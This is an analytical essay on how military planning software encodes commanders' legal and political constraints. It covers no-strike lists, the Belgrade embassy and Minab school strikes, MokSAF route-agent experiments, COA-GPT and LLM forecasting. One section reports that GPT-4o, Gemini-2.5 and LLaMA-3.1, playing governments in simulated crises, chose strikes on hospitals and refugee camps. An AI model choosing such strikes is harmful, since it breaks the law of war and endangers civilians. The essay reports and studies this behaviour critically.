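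The instruction gives two kinds of reason for putting something on the list. An attack might violate international law or an agreement, or it might damage relations with coalition partners or the local population. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Germany argued that because something can be listed for policy reasons, it must be clear that not every attack on a listed site would break the law. A commander may be able to get a political restriction lifted by asking the political authority that imposed it, but no such authority can waive the law of war. If software stores both kinds of restriction as "no strike", the commander cannot tell from that label which kind applies.

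Legal protection has conditions as well. If the enemy stores weapons in a school, the school can lose its protected status, and the regional commander may then approve it as a target. The map would still show the same outline. Partly for this reason, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands not to rely on images more than 90 days old when estimating civilian harm, although a commander could extend this to 180 days if nothing in the area seemed to have changed.

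Restricted targets go on a separate list. These are lawful targets that commanders have decided not to attack, or not to attack in certain ways. They may be concerned about the political effect, for example, or want to keep listening to the enemy's telephones. Each entry states the restriction, who asked for it, the reason, and who can approve an attack. This seems a good model for recording any political concern, since an officer who finds the entry a year later can learn why it exists and whom to ask.

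Casualty limits turn a moral and political judgment into a single number. Under the 2015 instruction, analysts estimated civilian casualties using population density tables from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a casualty factor for each type of weapon. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$N = A \times d \times f$$

where $A$ is the area the weapon affects, $d$ is the number of people per unit of area, and $f$ is the share of them who would become casualties. Suppose a strike affects 2,000 square metres of buildings, with 10 people per 1,000 square metres at night and 20 by day, and $f$ is 0.4. The estimate is 8 casualties at night and 16 by day. If the limit is 10, the local commander can approve the strike at night but must ask a superior by day.

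The limit of 10 is the number of civilian casualties a government will let a commander risk without asking permission, not an estimate. US forces called this limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value and removed it from their doctrine in 2018. Some field commanders had found that it delayed strikes they wanted to approve. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a number "you don't have the forcing mechanism" for a conversation about what is acceptable.

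She has a point, because a government that must supply a number has to think about civilian deaths before a campaign begins. The danger is that officers come to treat the number as an allowance. Even when the estimate is nine civilian deaths and the limit is ten, the law requires the commander to consider whether the military advantage justifies those deaths.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

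On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombing broke an unambiguous prohibition. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999), the deputy defence secretary told Congress that no one had the authority to attack embassies, "and everybody knew it".

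The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) explains that the planners had its street address but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer tried to locate it using three maps and a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate position. None of the maps showed the building. The officer picked out the embassy instead, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

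The no-strike system should have caught the mistake, but every database that included the embassy still listed it at its pre-1996 location, about four miles away. Reviewers looked for sensitive sites near the target and found none. They also checked the target's coordinates against a database entry that came from the same faulty work, so the two matched. Satellite images showed no flags or seals. At the *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, an official said that the 1997 map most people had used showed an unidentified building on the site and the embassy in its old location.

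American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody entered it in the database. One intelligence officer, who had heard of the target by chance, suspected that it was the wrong building, though not that it was an embassy. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike, then left for a training course. When he returned on 7 May, he found that the aircraft was already on its way. The people he reached that evening thought he was saying that the building was a different but still legitimate target.

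A program that enforced the list perfectly would have protected a building the embassy had left three years earlier. The embassy's new location was missing from the list, for a reason that is likely to recur. According to the CIA's statement, the databases were built "to catalog targets not non-targets", and updating them was dull work that agencies cut first when short of staff. Hamre considered the no-strike system sound in concept and blamed the out-of-date data. He noted that this was the only such error in more than 900 targets, a success rate of 99.9 percent. But the political damage depended on which building was hit, and China did not accept that the strike was an accident.

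Something similar seems to have happened on 28 February 2026, when an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New York Times (2026) reported that the building was once part of a military base but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings said that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found that an analyst's note had been missed and that systems did not exchange information.

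A fresh satellite image could have revealed the mistake in Minab, though not the one in Belgrade, because images of the Minab site showed blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that, according to military experts, the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. The military had used AI widely to select targets in the war, but according to Semafor this one probably came from a list that people had compiled over decades.

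Much of this rests on unnamed sources. Lawmakers were still demanding the investigation's findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The United States had also stopped some work that might reduce such errors. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how a strategy launched in 2022 called for mapping civilians' locations in real time, and how the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

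### What is lost

A rule's conditions are usually lost first, as they were when a rule about schools became a rectangle. Keeping them is mostly a matter of effort. A staff can enter term dates, or give a zone an expiry date as artillery staffs do, and the software will then apply the condition more reliably than a tired officer would. But people rarely state all the conditions of a rule, because they expect one another to recognise the exceptions. For example, no one would expect the school rule to stop an armoured ambulance from collecting an injured child.

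Such exceptions are hard to handle when the reason for the rule has been lost. Suppose the platoon has to move on a Sunday in March. It is term time, so the penalty applies, although there are no children at the school. If the army made the rule to prevent accidents, the tanks could safely take the short road. If it was responding to complaints from people who live nearby, Sunday may be the worst day of the week. Both reasons produce the same rule and the same rectangle, so neither the planner nor an officer who has only the map can determine which one applies.

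The problem gets worse when one staff hands over to another. A brigade might draw a zone around a village to keep tanks away because the elders are close to changing sides. Six months later the elders have changed sides and would welcome tanks, but the new brigade has inherited the zone without an explanation. Its officers may keep the zone for fear that it marks a minefield, or delete it because nobody can justify it, which would be dangerous if there were a minefield. A sentence explaining the zone would help the officers decide, even if the route planner could not read it.

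No way of entering concerns into the software helps with one that nobody thought to state. Ground that the staff has checked and found harmless looks the same on the screen as ground that nobody has considered, and software that avoids only forbidden zones will route through either. The commander may not remember the shrine until he sees a route drawn past it, so it helps to show him routes early enough for him to object. This works only if someone who would recognize the problem sees the plan. In Belgrade, the people who knew where the embassy was never saw the target, and nobody consulted them because, according to the CIA's statement, its location was "not a question that anyone reasonably would have asked".

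## What happened when people had to translate their constraints for a planning agent?

Even when a commander can state a concern clearly, entering it into planning software takes time and attention away from the plan. Researchers measured some of this loss in the MokSAF experiments of 1999 and 2000.

The three players in each team already knew one another and took the roles of Alpha, Bravo and Charlie. Their platoons started from different places and together had to bring a set list of vehicles to a meeting point. The players chose from tanks, artillery, amphibious vehicles, Humvees, ambulances, engineers, fuel trucks and infantry on foot. No two platoons were supposed to use the same path. Players could type messages to one or both teammates and lay a teammate's route over their own map. After half an hour of training, each team did two 15-minute trials. The second trial used the same terrain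 but had new starting points, meeting points and vehicle requirements.

A briefing map marked areas that the platoons had to visit or avoid. The areas to avoid represented the intangible constraints. Players dealt with these areas differently depending on which of three route-planning agents their team had.

| Agent | What the player did | What the agent did | Teams in 1999 | Teams in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
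| Automatic | Chose vehicles and drew rectangles around areas to avoid | Planned the whole route | 10 | 10 |
| Corridor | Chose vehicles and drew a rough route | Found the best path within the corridor the player had drawn | none | 10 |
| Critic | Chose vehicles and drew the exact route | Reported impassable ground, broken constraints or too little fuel | 5 | 5 |

The researchers called the three agents autonomous, cooperative and naive. All three used the same terrain data, but they differed in how much players had to translate for them. A player who wanted to keep tanks away from a minefield had to mark it for the autonomous agent. With either of the other agents, the player could draw the route elsewhere without telling the software why.

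Lenox and colleagues therefore predicted that the critic would do better, relative to the automatic agent, as a problem's intangible constraints became more complex. A player with many such constraints might find it quicker to draw one sensible route than to mark off everything that made the other routes unacceptable.

### The 1999 pilot

In the pilot, people had routes ready to share with their teammates sooner if their team had the automatic agent rather than the critic. Two papers report this but give different times. Lenox and colleagues' project report lists times separately for the three roles, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, while Payne and colleagues give one figure for each trial. The table averages the project report's times across the three roles and converts all times to minutes.

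| Time before sharing a route | Automatic agent | Critic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, project report | 5.4 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Trial 1, Payne's paper | 2.9 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trial 2, project report | 3.6 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Trial 2, Payne's paper | 2.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 |

Neither paper explains the discrepancy. Payne and colleagues may have recorded when the first of the three teammates shared a route. If so, their figure could not be higher than the project report's average for the fastest role, and it isn't in any of the four cases. Other explanations are possible, so neither set of times is reliable enough to quote as exact. The automatic agent's lead is more dependable, at roughly two and a half to three and a half minutes in both papers, although for one player, Bravo, the difference in the project report narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

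The automatic agent's users also finished with shorter routes overall, measured by the number of map points in each route. In the first trial, the average gap between the two groups was 77 points for Alpha but about 5 for Bravo, so the agent's usefulness depended heavily on a player's starting position. The critic's users changed the length of their routes more than the automatic agent's users did between first sharing them and the end of the trial. Payne and colleagues suggest that the critic users' early drafts needed more repair.

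The automatic agent saved its users about a fifth of a 15-minute trial. One argument for automating route planning is that people can use such time to think about the rest of the plan, but these users chose their vehicles no better than the critic's users did. None of the fifteen teams got all the required vehicles to the meeting point. Payne and colleagues write that the players spent their time refining their own routes instead of coordinating, and in a later summary they report that players neglected vehicle choice with all three agents. Players could see their routes on the map and keep improving them, but each could leave a shared problem such as a missing fuel truck to the other two.

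Players in both groups complained. Users of the automatic agent were tired of steering it with rectangles and often said they wished they could "just draw the route by hand".

The players who did draw their routes by hand struggled. The program joined their clicks with straight lines, so following a bend in a road took several clicks. If a line strayed a point or two off the road, the platoon had to cross slow ground, and if it touched an obstacle, the route was invalid. To avoid these errors, players had to work at the highest magnification, where they could not see the start and the meeting point together. Lenox and colleagues compare the experience to hiking with a compass, because players could keep to roughly the right direction but could not take advantage of the wider terrain.

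The pilot was therefore a poor test of whether it is better for software to plan or to criticise, because it compared a good automatic planner with a critic attached to a bad drawing tool. Lenox and colleagues acknowledged that the critic needed substantial revision and hoped a better version would allow a more thorough comparison.

### The corridor agent

The corridor agent removed most of that tedious work by following the bends and avoiding the trees itself. In the 2000 study of 25 teams, Lenox and colleagues compared it with the other two agents. Teams with the corridor agent or the automatic agent found more efficient routes, reached the meeting point earlier and used less fuel than teams with the critic.

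This may not be a second, independent result in favor of the automatic agent. The study had ten automatic teams and five critic teams, as in the pilot, and the papers do not say whether they were the same people. The 2000 paper says its teams used version 1.0 of MokSAF, while the pilot papers mention version 2.0, which suggests separate groups unless one of the numbers is a mistake.

*Task characteristics and intelligent aiding*, by Lenox and colleagues, describes the different problems posed in the two trials. In the harder one, the best plan for the team required Alpha to accept a worse result for himself. He had to bring several slow vehicles and combat engineers, who used a lot of fuel, so he would arrive slightly late. Bravo had to bring a fuel truck and some of the other slow units. Charlie had to bring only amphibious vehicles and troops, because her teammates could move everything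 else to the meeting point more efficiently. Nobody could find this plan by looking for the fastest route from one starting point.

None of the five critic teams had a valid plan for meeting up when they first shared their routes, and only two had one by the end. Several corridor teams also lacked complete plans at first sharing, but all ten had successful ones by the end. With so few teams, it is worth checking whether luck could explain the difference. Three of these fifteen teams failed. If the choice between the two agents made no difference, the probability that all three failures would be among the five critic teams is

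$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{15}{3}} = \frac{10}{455} \approx 0.02$$

The result is therefore unlikely to be due to luck. The awkward drawing tool is a very likely explanation, but the groups may also have differed from the start, since the papers do not mention assigning teams to agents at random.

The comparison between the automatic and corridor agents is more informative, because both used the same algorithm and spared the player the fiddly drawing. By the end of the harder trial, the two agents' routes were of similar quality. But the corridor teams came closer to the best choice of vehicles, even though neither agent helped with that choice. Alphas with the corridor agent were more willing to arrive late themselves to bring units their teammates could not.

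The size of this advantage is hard to tell. Lenox and colleagues call the automatic teams' decisions "slightly less appropriate" in the results section of their 2000 paper, but in the discussion they say that the corridor teams did "substantially better". They report no significance test for this comparison.

In the easier trial, the shortest routes for Alpha and Charlie crossed, so one of them had to go another way. Most teams managed this. The corridor teams did it slightly more efficiently, but the differences between the automatic and corridor agents were not significant.

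The automatic agent still had one clear advantage: it produced a usable first plan quickly. Lenox and colleagues say that if the teams in the harder trial had been forced to act on the plans they first shared, the automatic agent would have been the only acceptable choice. The corridor agent was better when the team had time to discuss and revise. The researchers conclude that no one way of dividing control between people and software is best under all conditions. A staff with ten minutes to plan might reasonably choose a different agent from one planning for next week.

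### Why the automatic agent's users coordinated less well

In *Agent Roles in Human Teams*, Lewis and colleagues blame the work of translation, which they argue diverted players using the automatic agent from choosing and coordinating routes to a different kind of task, representing constraints. A player working out where to put a rectangle is thinking about what the software needs to know, so when a teammate asks whether she could take the northern road and bring the ambulances, she has not been thinking about either.

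In *Task characteristics and intelligent aiding*, Lenox and colleagues put more emphasis on what the player no longer had to do. Someone who sketches a corridor has to look at the ground between the start and the meeting point. She may notice a river across the direct route and offer to bring the team's amphibious vehicles, which could cross it, so that she chooses the route and the vehicles together. Someone who receives a finished route can treat these as separate choices and may never notice the river. The researchers call this a loss of situational awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them) and consider it a serious hazard of adding agents to human teams.

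These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If drawing rectangles distracts players, a quicker way to enter constraints, perhaps by typing or speaking, should fix the problem. If players coordinate badly because they have not worked on the route themselves, easier entry won't help and might make things worse, since they would have even less reason to study the map. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by running a trial with no areas to avoid. If the automatic teams then coordinated as well as the corridor teams, drawing rectangles was the cause. The MokSAF papers report no such trial.

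The evidence from players' messages is inconclusive. Lewis and colleagues suggest that users of the automatic agent were less ready to communicate about routes. But Lenox and colleagues found no significant differences in communication between the three groups, except that the corridor teams sent slightly more coordinating messages. They also doubt that the automatic agent's users were too busy to coordinate, because the two groups performed similarly in other respects.

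An experiment with a simulated naval radar gives some support to the idea that translation is the problem. Lewis and colleagues asked players to decide whether each contact was an aircraft, a ship or a submarine, and whether it was civilian or military. An agent helped only with the first question. It gave some players a list of readings, gave others a table that sorted the readings into categories, and told the rest its conclusion and how certain it was. Players were most accurate when the agent told them its conclusion. They also did better on the civilian or military question, which the agent didn't help with.

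So taking a whole task away from people does not always make them worse at a related one. In the radar game, the system already had all the readings, and the player did not have to explain anything to the agent before it could answer. MokSAF's automatic agent could not produce an acceptable route until the player had told it which areas to avoid. This difference could explain the contrasting results, though the games differed in many other ways, and the radar players worked alone.

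In another radar experiment, with teams of three, Lewis and colleagues compared agents that helped individuals with agents that helped the team. One team agent automatically passed each reading to the player who needed it, and another displayed which player had access to which data. Both appeared more effective than an agent that kept track of each player's own readings. MokSAF's players might have benefited from similar help. A simple program that compared the vehicles in all three platoons with the required list would have addressed the task they neglected most, without needing any information about minefields or schools.

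### What the experiments did not test

MokSAF's experimenters had already done the hardest part of the translation by giving players a map with the areas marked, so the players' job was closer to copying. A commander who worries about the elders of a village must notice the concern, decide how much it matters, and work out where on the map it applies. The players still found their simpler job frustrating, which suggests the full job would be worse, at least with the same tools.

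The players also could not have cared very much about the constraints. In the game, entering a forbidden area broke a rule in the briefing, but it did not kill anyone or lose an ally. The game did not simulate platoon morale or governments' reactions to the routes.

The published results also omit how often a finished route entered an area that the briefing had told players to avoid, though they include route length, arrival time, fuel, vehicles and messages. An agent that made its users ignore the constraints could have scored well on all the route measures. Readers therefore cannot tell from these measures whether the rectangles were a suitable way to encode intangible constraints, which was one of the questions that Payne and colleagues set out to investigate.

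The participants came from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, and the papers do not report any military experience. Experienced officers might have thought of the fuel truck without prompting, but they might also have noticed more that could go wrong and so had more concerns to enter. Their results could therefore have been better or worse. Testing them would have shown whether half an hour of training was enough to make the game a fair model of staff work. Lenox and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be demonstrated" whether the corridor agent's advantage was a general principle or a product of these particular agents and scenarios.

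### Would the critic ever have caught up?

The experiments also did not settle whether the critic would do better against the automatic agent as intangible constraints became more complex, as predicted. The automatic agent had the best results throughout the pilot, but this shows only that the pilot's constraints were not enough to reverse the result. Payne and colleagues, writing about the same pilot, had asked whether the automatic agent would become *more* useful as constraints grew more complex, so the researchers seem to have been unsure which way the effect would go.

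To find out, they would have had to give some teams more complicated constraints than others and compare the results. In the 2000 study, Lenox and colleagues found that the automatic and corridor agents helped consistently across the range of difficulty they tested. But they measured difficulty by how many map squares the best route crossed and how often it reversed direction. This measure leaves out the complexity of the constraints, so a short drive past a school, a shrine and a disputed boundary would count as easy.

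A rough calculation shows what such a test would need to measure. If the automatic agent's user starts with a lead of $L$ minutes, and each additional constraint takes that user $d$ minutes longer to handle than it takes the critic's user, the critic catches up after

$$n = \frac{L}{d}$$

additional constraints. The lead in the pilot was about 3 minutes. If drawing and adjusting a rectangle took half a minute longer than bending a hand-drawn line, six more constraints would be enough. If it took only six seconds longer, the critic would need thirty, and few commanders could keep thirty concerns in mind while drawing a line. Nobody measured $d$. It would probably be largest for rules with conditions, such as avoiding schools in term time, because a player drawing by hand can take the date into account without having to represent it.

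A better drawing tool would also reduce $L$, and the corridor agent was in effect such a tool. Like the critic's users, its users didn't have to explain their reasons, and they didn't have to struggle with the software over every bend in the road. But a later staff can learn even less about the commander's reasons from a sketched corridor than from a rectangle.

### Guiding a planner with goals and preferences

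Later researchers have given people other ways to guide a planner. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues studied operators who supervised a network of unmanned vehicles through a goal-based interface. They argue that automated planners are essential for this work because they find paths and allocate resources faster than people do, but that such planners can be brittle when something unexpected happens. The operator's experience is meant to compensate for this brittleness. An operator who can set a goal does not have to rule out every way of failing to reach it, but the planner must still be able to represent the goal.

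Shah, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested a method in which users describe a high-level strategy and the planner treats it as soft preferences that, like penalties, it may override. In an experiment with human subjects, this produced statistically significant improvements in the plans. The result suggests that people can tell a planner something useful without specifying every detail. But the strategies were meant to help the planner search for a near-optimal plan in a problem too large for it to solve quickly alone. A faster search would not help a commander whose concern is missing from the planner's measure of a good plan.

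## Do language models take in what earlier planning agents could not?

A commander can tell a language model to keep tanks away from a school without drawing a rectangle or choosing a penalty. The route planner of 1999 had no information about mutinies, sieges, coalition politics or holy cities, but a language model has learned from much of what people have written about them, so commanders don't have to supply all the background themselves. However, they have less control over how the software interprets what they tell it.

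### The school rule as a sentence

Suppose the commander types, "On exercises in term time, keep heavy vehicles away from schools." This sentence includes all four of the rule's conditions, whereas the rectangle recorded only the location. A model that has the date, the term calendar and the vehicle list can send tanks down the short road in August and light trucks down it all year. It can probably also infer that an armoured ambulance may go to collect an injured child. If the commander adds that people living nearby had complained about the noise, the model has a reason to avoid the road even on a Sunday in March, when the school is closed, and the next staff can read why the rule was made.

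A rectangle is at least predictable, because the planner will never route a vehicle through it. It is unclear from the sentence how far "away" is, whether a 12-tonne carrier counts as heavy, or whether the rule still holds if the detour makes the platoon miss its deadline. A driver who was unsure would ask. A model may also respond with a question, or it may pick an interpretation and return a finished route with no sign that it made a choice. If another officer rephrases the rule or reruns the request, the model may pick a different interpretation.

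Small risks of this kind add up. If a model interprets each instruction as the commander meant it with probability $q$, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all $n$ instructions right with probability $q^n$. With 20 instructions and a $q$ of 0.98,

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so one plan in three would contain at least one misreading. The 98 percent is only an illustration, and real mistakes may cluster in a few badly worded rules, which would leave more plans free of them.

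A staff could recover some predictability by having the model turn the sentence into settings for an ordinary route planner. The model might define "heavy" as over 15 tonnes and "away" as 200 metres, and allow a detour of up to 20 minutes to follow the rule. The commander then checks three numbers, which is easier than inventing them, and the planner applies them the same way every time. But the 20-minute limit is a value judgment, and it comes from the model unless the commander changes it.

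Sentences are also worse than rectangles at showing where something is. Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, worked with the US Army's staff college on software that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft orders for exercises. When they described the terrain and the units' positions only in text, language models often misread the layout, confused directions or failed to connect the terrain with the movement of troops. Detailed map images did not solve the problem, because their irrelevant features overwhelmed the model. The researchers instead gave it simplified maps that showed only the features relevant to each question, and a network of waypoints on which a program could calculate routes. Newer models may need less of this help, but the difficulty of describing locations in text probably helps explain why the Army Research Laboratory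 now lets leaders guide COA-GPT, which began with typed instructions, by drawing on a map.

### Planning from written instructions

The original *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) was an early attempt to produce whole courses of action from ordinary language. It prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to act as a military commander's assistant and gave it short passages of doctrine on attack and defence, the mission, a description of the terrain and every unit's position. Within seconds the model returned a plan with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit.

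They tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. A person then gave the model written feedback, first asking for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. In a second message, the person asked for the scouts to hold one bridge and for the other ground units to split into two groups and advance on the enemy's artillery. The model revised the plan as instructed each time.

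Each version of the system produced five plans, each run ten times. Average scores were higher and varied less with feedback. The best version scored within 3.4 percent of a human expert and beat programs trained specifically on this scenario, one of them through 112,000 simulated battles.

Goecks and Waytowich conclude that the system produces plans that match the commander's intent, but their test was narrower than that. Every plan got the same two messages, whatever its faults, and these told particular units what to do instead of stating a purpose. The mission didn't mention a town, an ally or a civilian. If a commander had asked the model to keep a town's goodwill, it could have put that into the summary, but it could give units only two commands. One sent a unit to a point on the map, fighting any enemy it met on the way, and the other made it attack a particular enemy unit. Neither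 would have let the model tell a column to take a longer route or stop to talk to the elders.

COA-GPT's plans also led to more friendly losses than the other methods did, even after feedback. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because each unit followed its opening command until the battle ended, while the human expert and the rival programs could give new commands throughout. Commander's intent is supposed to guide units when the plan no longer fits, but the simulated units had no way to use it. The scoring may also have hidden some of the losses. A plan gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost, so trading one for the other left the score unchanged. No commander was asked about this rate of exchange, and many would not accept it.

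There is little public evidence on how newer planners perform. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note that secrecy and commercial restrictions have kept published evaluations of complete systems rare. They propose a system in which a language model interprets the operational plan during mission analysis.

### The Stakeholder Mapper

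Language models can also help before a plan exists, by suggesting who might react to one. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded an agent for this called the Stakeholder Mapper. Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, in *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, explain that it grew out of an exercise in which several people look at the same pig. A child sees a pet, a vet sees a patient and a farmer sees income. Planners name an issue, such as a proposed attack on a port, and the agent draws a diagram of the people and groups with an interest in it. It also describes each one's point of view and shows the passages it used from the source documents.

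The researchers tried the agent in January 2024 with two former military planners, using the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily as the planning problem. The agent used Falcon 40B, an openly available language model that could run on the team's own computers. It drew on a small collection of documents about the invasion and a transcript of planners talking during an earlier week of mission analysis.

The transcript matters because staffs usually record only what they agree on. During a discussion, a planner may mention that a certain general will resent taking orders from a rival. The remark is left out of the written plan, but software can find it in the transcript. Collins would call this relational knowledge, and the staff can capture it without interviewing anybody. However, a transcript can't include what the planners all took for granted and so never mentioned. It also mixes sound judgments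 with jokes, guesses and ideas that were soon rejected. Officers who know that software is storing what they say may also become more careful about how they discuss an ally.

The planners reported that the agent found stakeholders they had not considered, or had not known about, and saved them from searching the documents themselves. The diagram also prompted them to discuss what each group might do. Each answer took 10 to 15 minutes, so the planners carried on with other work in the meantime. A second agent, meant to listen to the planners, suggest issues and pass on requests, did not work yet, so researchers had to stand in for it.

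The planners had more complaints about a sister agent, which they tried in March. It proposed "decisive conditions", changes in the situation that would give the commander a marked advantage. The planners found some of its proposals useful and new, but others too deductive, as if the agent had worked backwards from the goal, and some too small in scale for a campaign plan. Turner and colleagues attribute the deductive proposals to thin records of how the planners had analysed the problem, which forced the agent to rely on the better-documented goal. They think the planners' conversations probably contain the missing reasoning.

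The paper concludes that the planners and agent together produced a richer analysis than either could have alone. The trial can't establish this, because it had no group working without the agent. The two planners also belonged to the research team and had led the planning week that supplied some of the data. Their involvement makes it more impressive that the agent identified stakeholders they had missed, but the paper doesn't say which ones or whether any would have changed the plan. The model may also have learned from eighty years of historical writing about what each party wanted in Sicily in 1943, and staff planning an operation for next month would have no such literature to draw on.

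### Can a model reason without precedent?

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that software of this kind will never be of more than limited use in command. They say machine learning relies on inductive logic, which extends patterns in past cases to new ones, but war requires abductive logic, which looks for an explanation of something observed. For example, an officer who finds a village market empty on market day might infer that the villagers expect an attack. In their view, more data and computing power won't solve the problem because the two kinds of logic are not interchangeable.

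Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, apply this argument to language models and support it with an exercise held on 1 July 2025. Army officers training as strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack, with help from Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o. The students settled on a policy far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. But the lead facilitator noticed that neither the students nor the model had brought up Taiwan, which would almost certainly matter in a crisis between the United States and China. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the model's dependence on patterns, since nothing in the scenario or the students' papers pointed to Taiwan.

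The example doesn't fit the theory very well, because the subject of Taiwan has precedent. People have written for decades about its place in a possible war between China and the United States, and GPT-4o had certainly learned from some of that writing. It failed to mention something it had information about, which is a real fault but not the one the theory describes. The students failed too, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack abductive logic. Even the facilitator seems to have relied on a pattern, because he remarked that student proposals had been omitting Taiwan ever since it dropped out of the news.

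Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal, and one omission can't show that a system can't do something. They add that no amount of prompting will produce unforeseen insights from a limited model, but they don't report anyone asking Donovan what the group had overlooked. The Stakeholder Mapper, with an older and weaker model, did name parties that experienced planners had missed, because its designers had built it to look for them. A staff probably can't count on a model to point out what a narrow question leaves out.

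Part of the dispute comes from using "abductive" in two senses. Philosophers usually mean reasoning to the best explanation, which often has plenty of precedent, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. Wilcox and Metcalf mean reaching a decision about something that has never happened before. They cite Lawrence Freedman's study of command since the Korean War, which found no meaningful pattern in commanders' decisions. If there really is no pattern, neither software nor commanders can learn one. Kahneman and Klein argue that human intuition becomes unreliable when the environment has no regular cues.

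A deeper problem with Hunter and Bowen's argument is that learning from past examples does not limit a system to repeating them, any more than it limits an officer who learned from past wars. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for many years, so the proofs can't have been in their training data. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had thought that language models weren't good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that this is "clearly no longer the case" now that they can solve important open problems in mathematics.

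These results refute the general claim that machine learning can't produce anything new, but they don't show that a model will correctly explain why a market is empty. A mathematical system can discard a thousand bad proofs and keep one that passes a check. A staff with five explanations of the enemy's behaviour has no such check, and may not learn which was right until after the battle, or ever. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that a plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite resting on a false correlation.

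Pfaff, who works at the US Army War College, also thinks commanders must often reason abductively, but he thinks machines can help by producing candidate explanations. In his account, people interpret these explanations, weigh the risks and decide how to act, and the staff then revises its view as events unfold. This seems a better account than a strict division between human and machine logic. An officer can use the suggestion that the villagers have had a warning, whatever kind of logic produced it, as long as someone then checks whether it is true.

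### Moral limits in a simulated war

A model may have learned the law of war and still produce plans that break it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Each model played 30 simulations of a 14-turn crisis, controlling all six countries involved. On every turn, it chose three actions for each country from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the strikes on the list were against purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were against places with both civilian and military uses, such as a railway station.

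| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

Drinkall treats every purely civilian strike as an apparent breach of the rule that armies must distinguish between civilian and military targets. Because no one should ever choose such a strike, even Gemini's figure is too high. But the models were far from indifferent to the rule. Six countries making three choices on each of 14 turns make 252 choices in all. Countries that picked at random would strike civilian targets in five cases out of 30, giving

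$$252 \times \frac{5}{30} = 42$$

civilian strikes per simulation. LLaMA chose them about a twelfth as often as that, and Gemini about a forty-seventh.

In these simulations, a legal prohibition worked like a large penalty, when it should have been a hard constraint. The models usually avoided hospitals and refugee camps, but other considerations sometimes outweighed the prohibition. The expected harm per strike also grew as the crisis went on. Drinkall estimated civilian casualties for each strike on a civilian or dual-use target from three historical attacks of the same kind, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

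The simulations don't predict how often a staff's planning tool would propose an unlawful strike. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to use them, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. The models were also playing governments in a game, not advising a commander, and all three are now old. The differences between them are harder to dismiss, since LLaMA chose significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini in otherwise identical simulations. An army that chooses a model for planning may therefore also be choosing, unintentionally, how readily its software will put civilians at risk. An ordinary program can enforce absolute prohibitions by checking every proposed target against the no-strike list and rejecting any match, whatever reasons the model gives, but this depends on the list being accurate and complete.

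### Forecasting how others will react

Political effects seemed out of software's reach partly because somebody had to predict how distant audiences would respond. Language models have become much better at such predictions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

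| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
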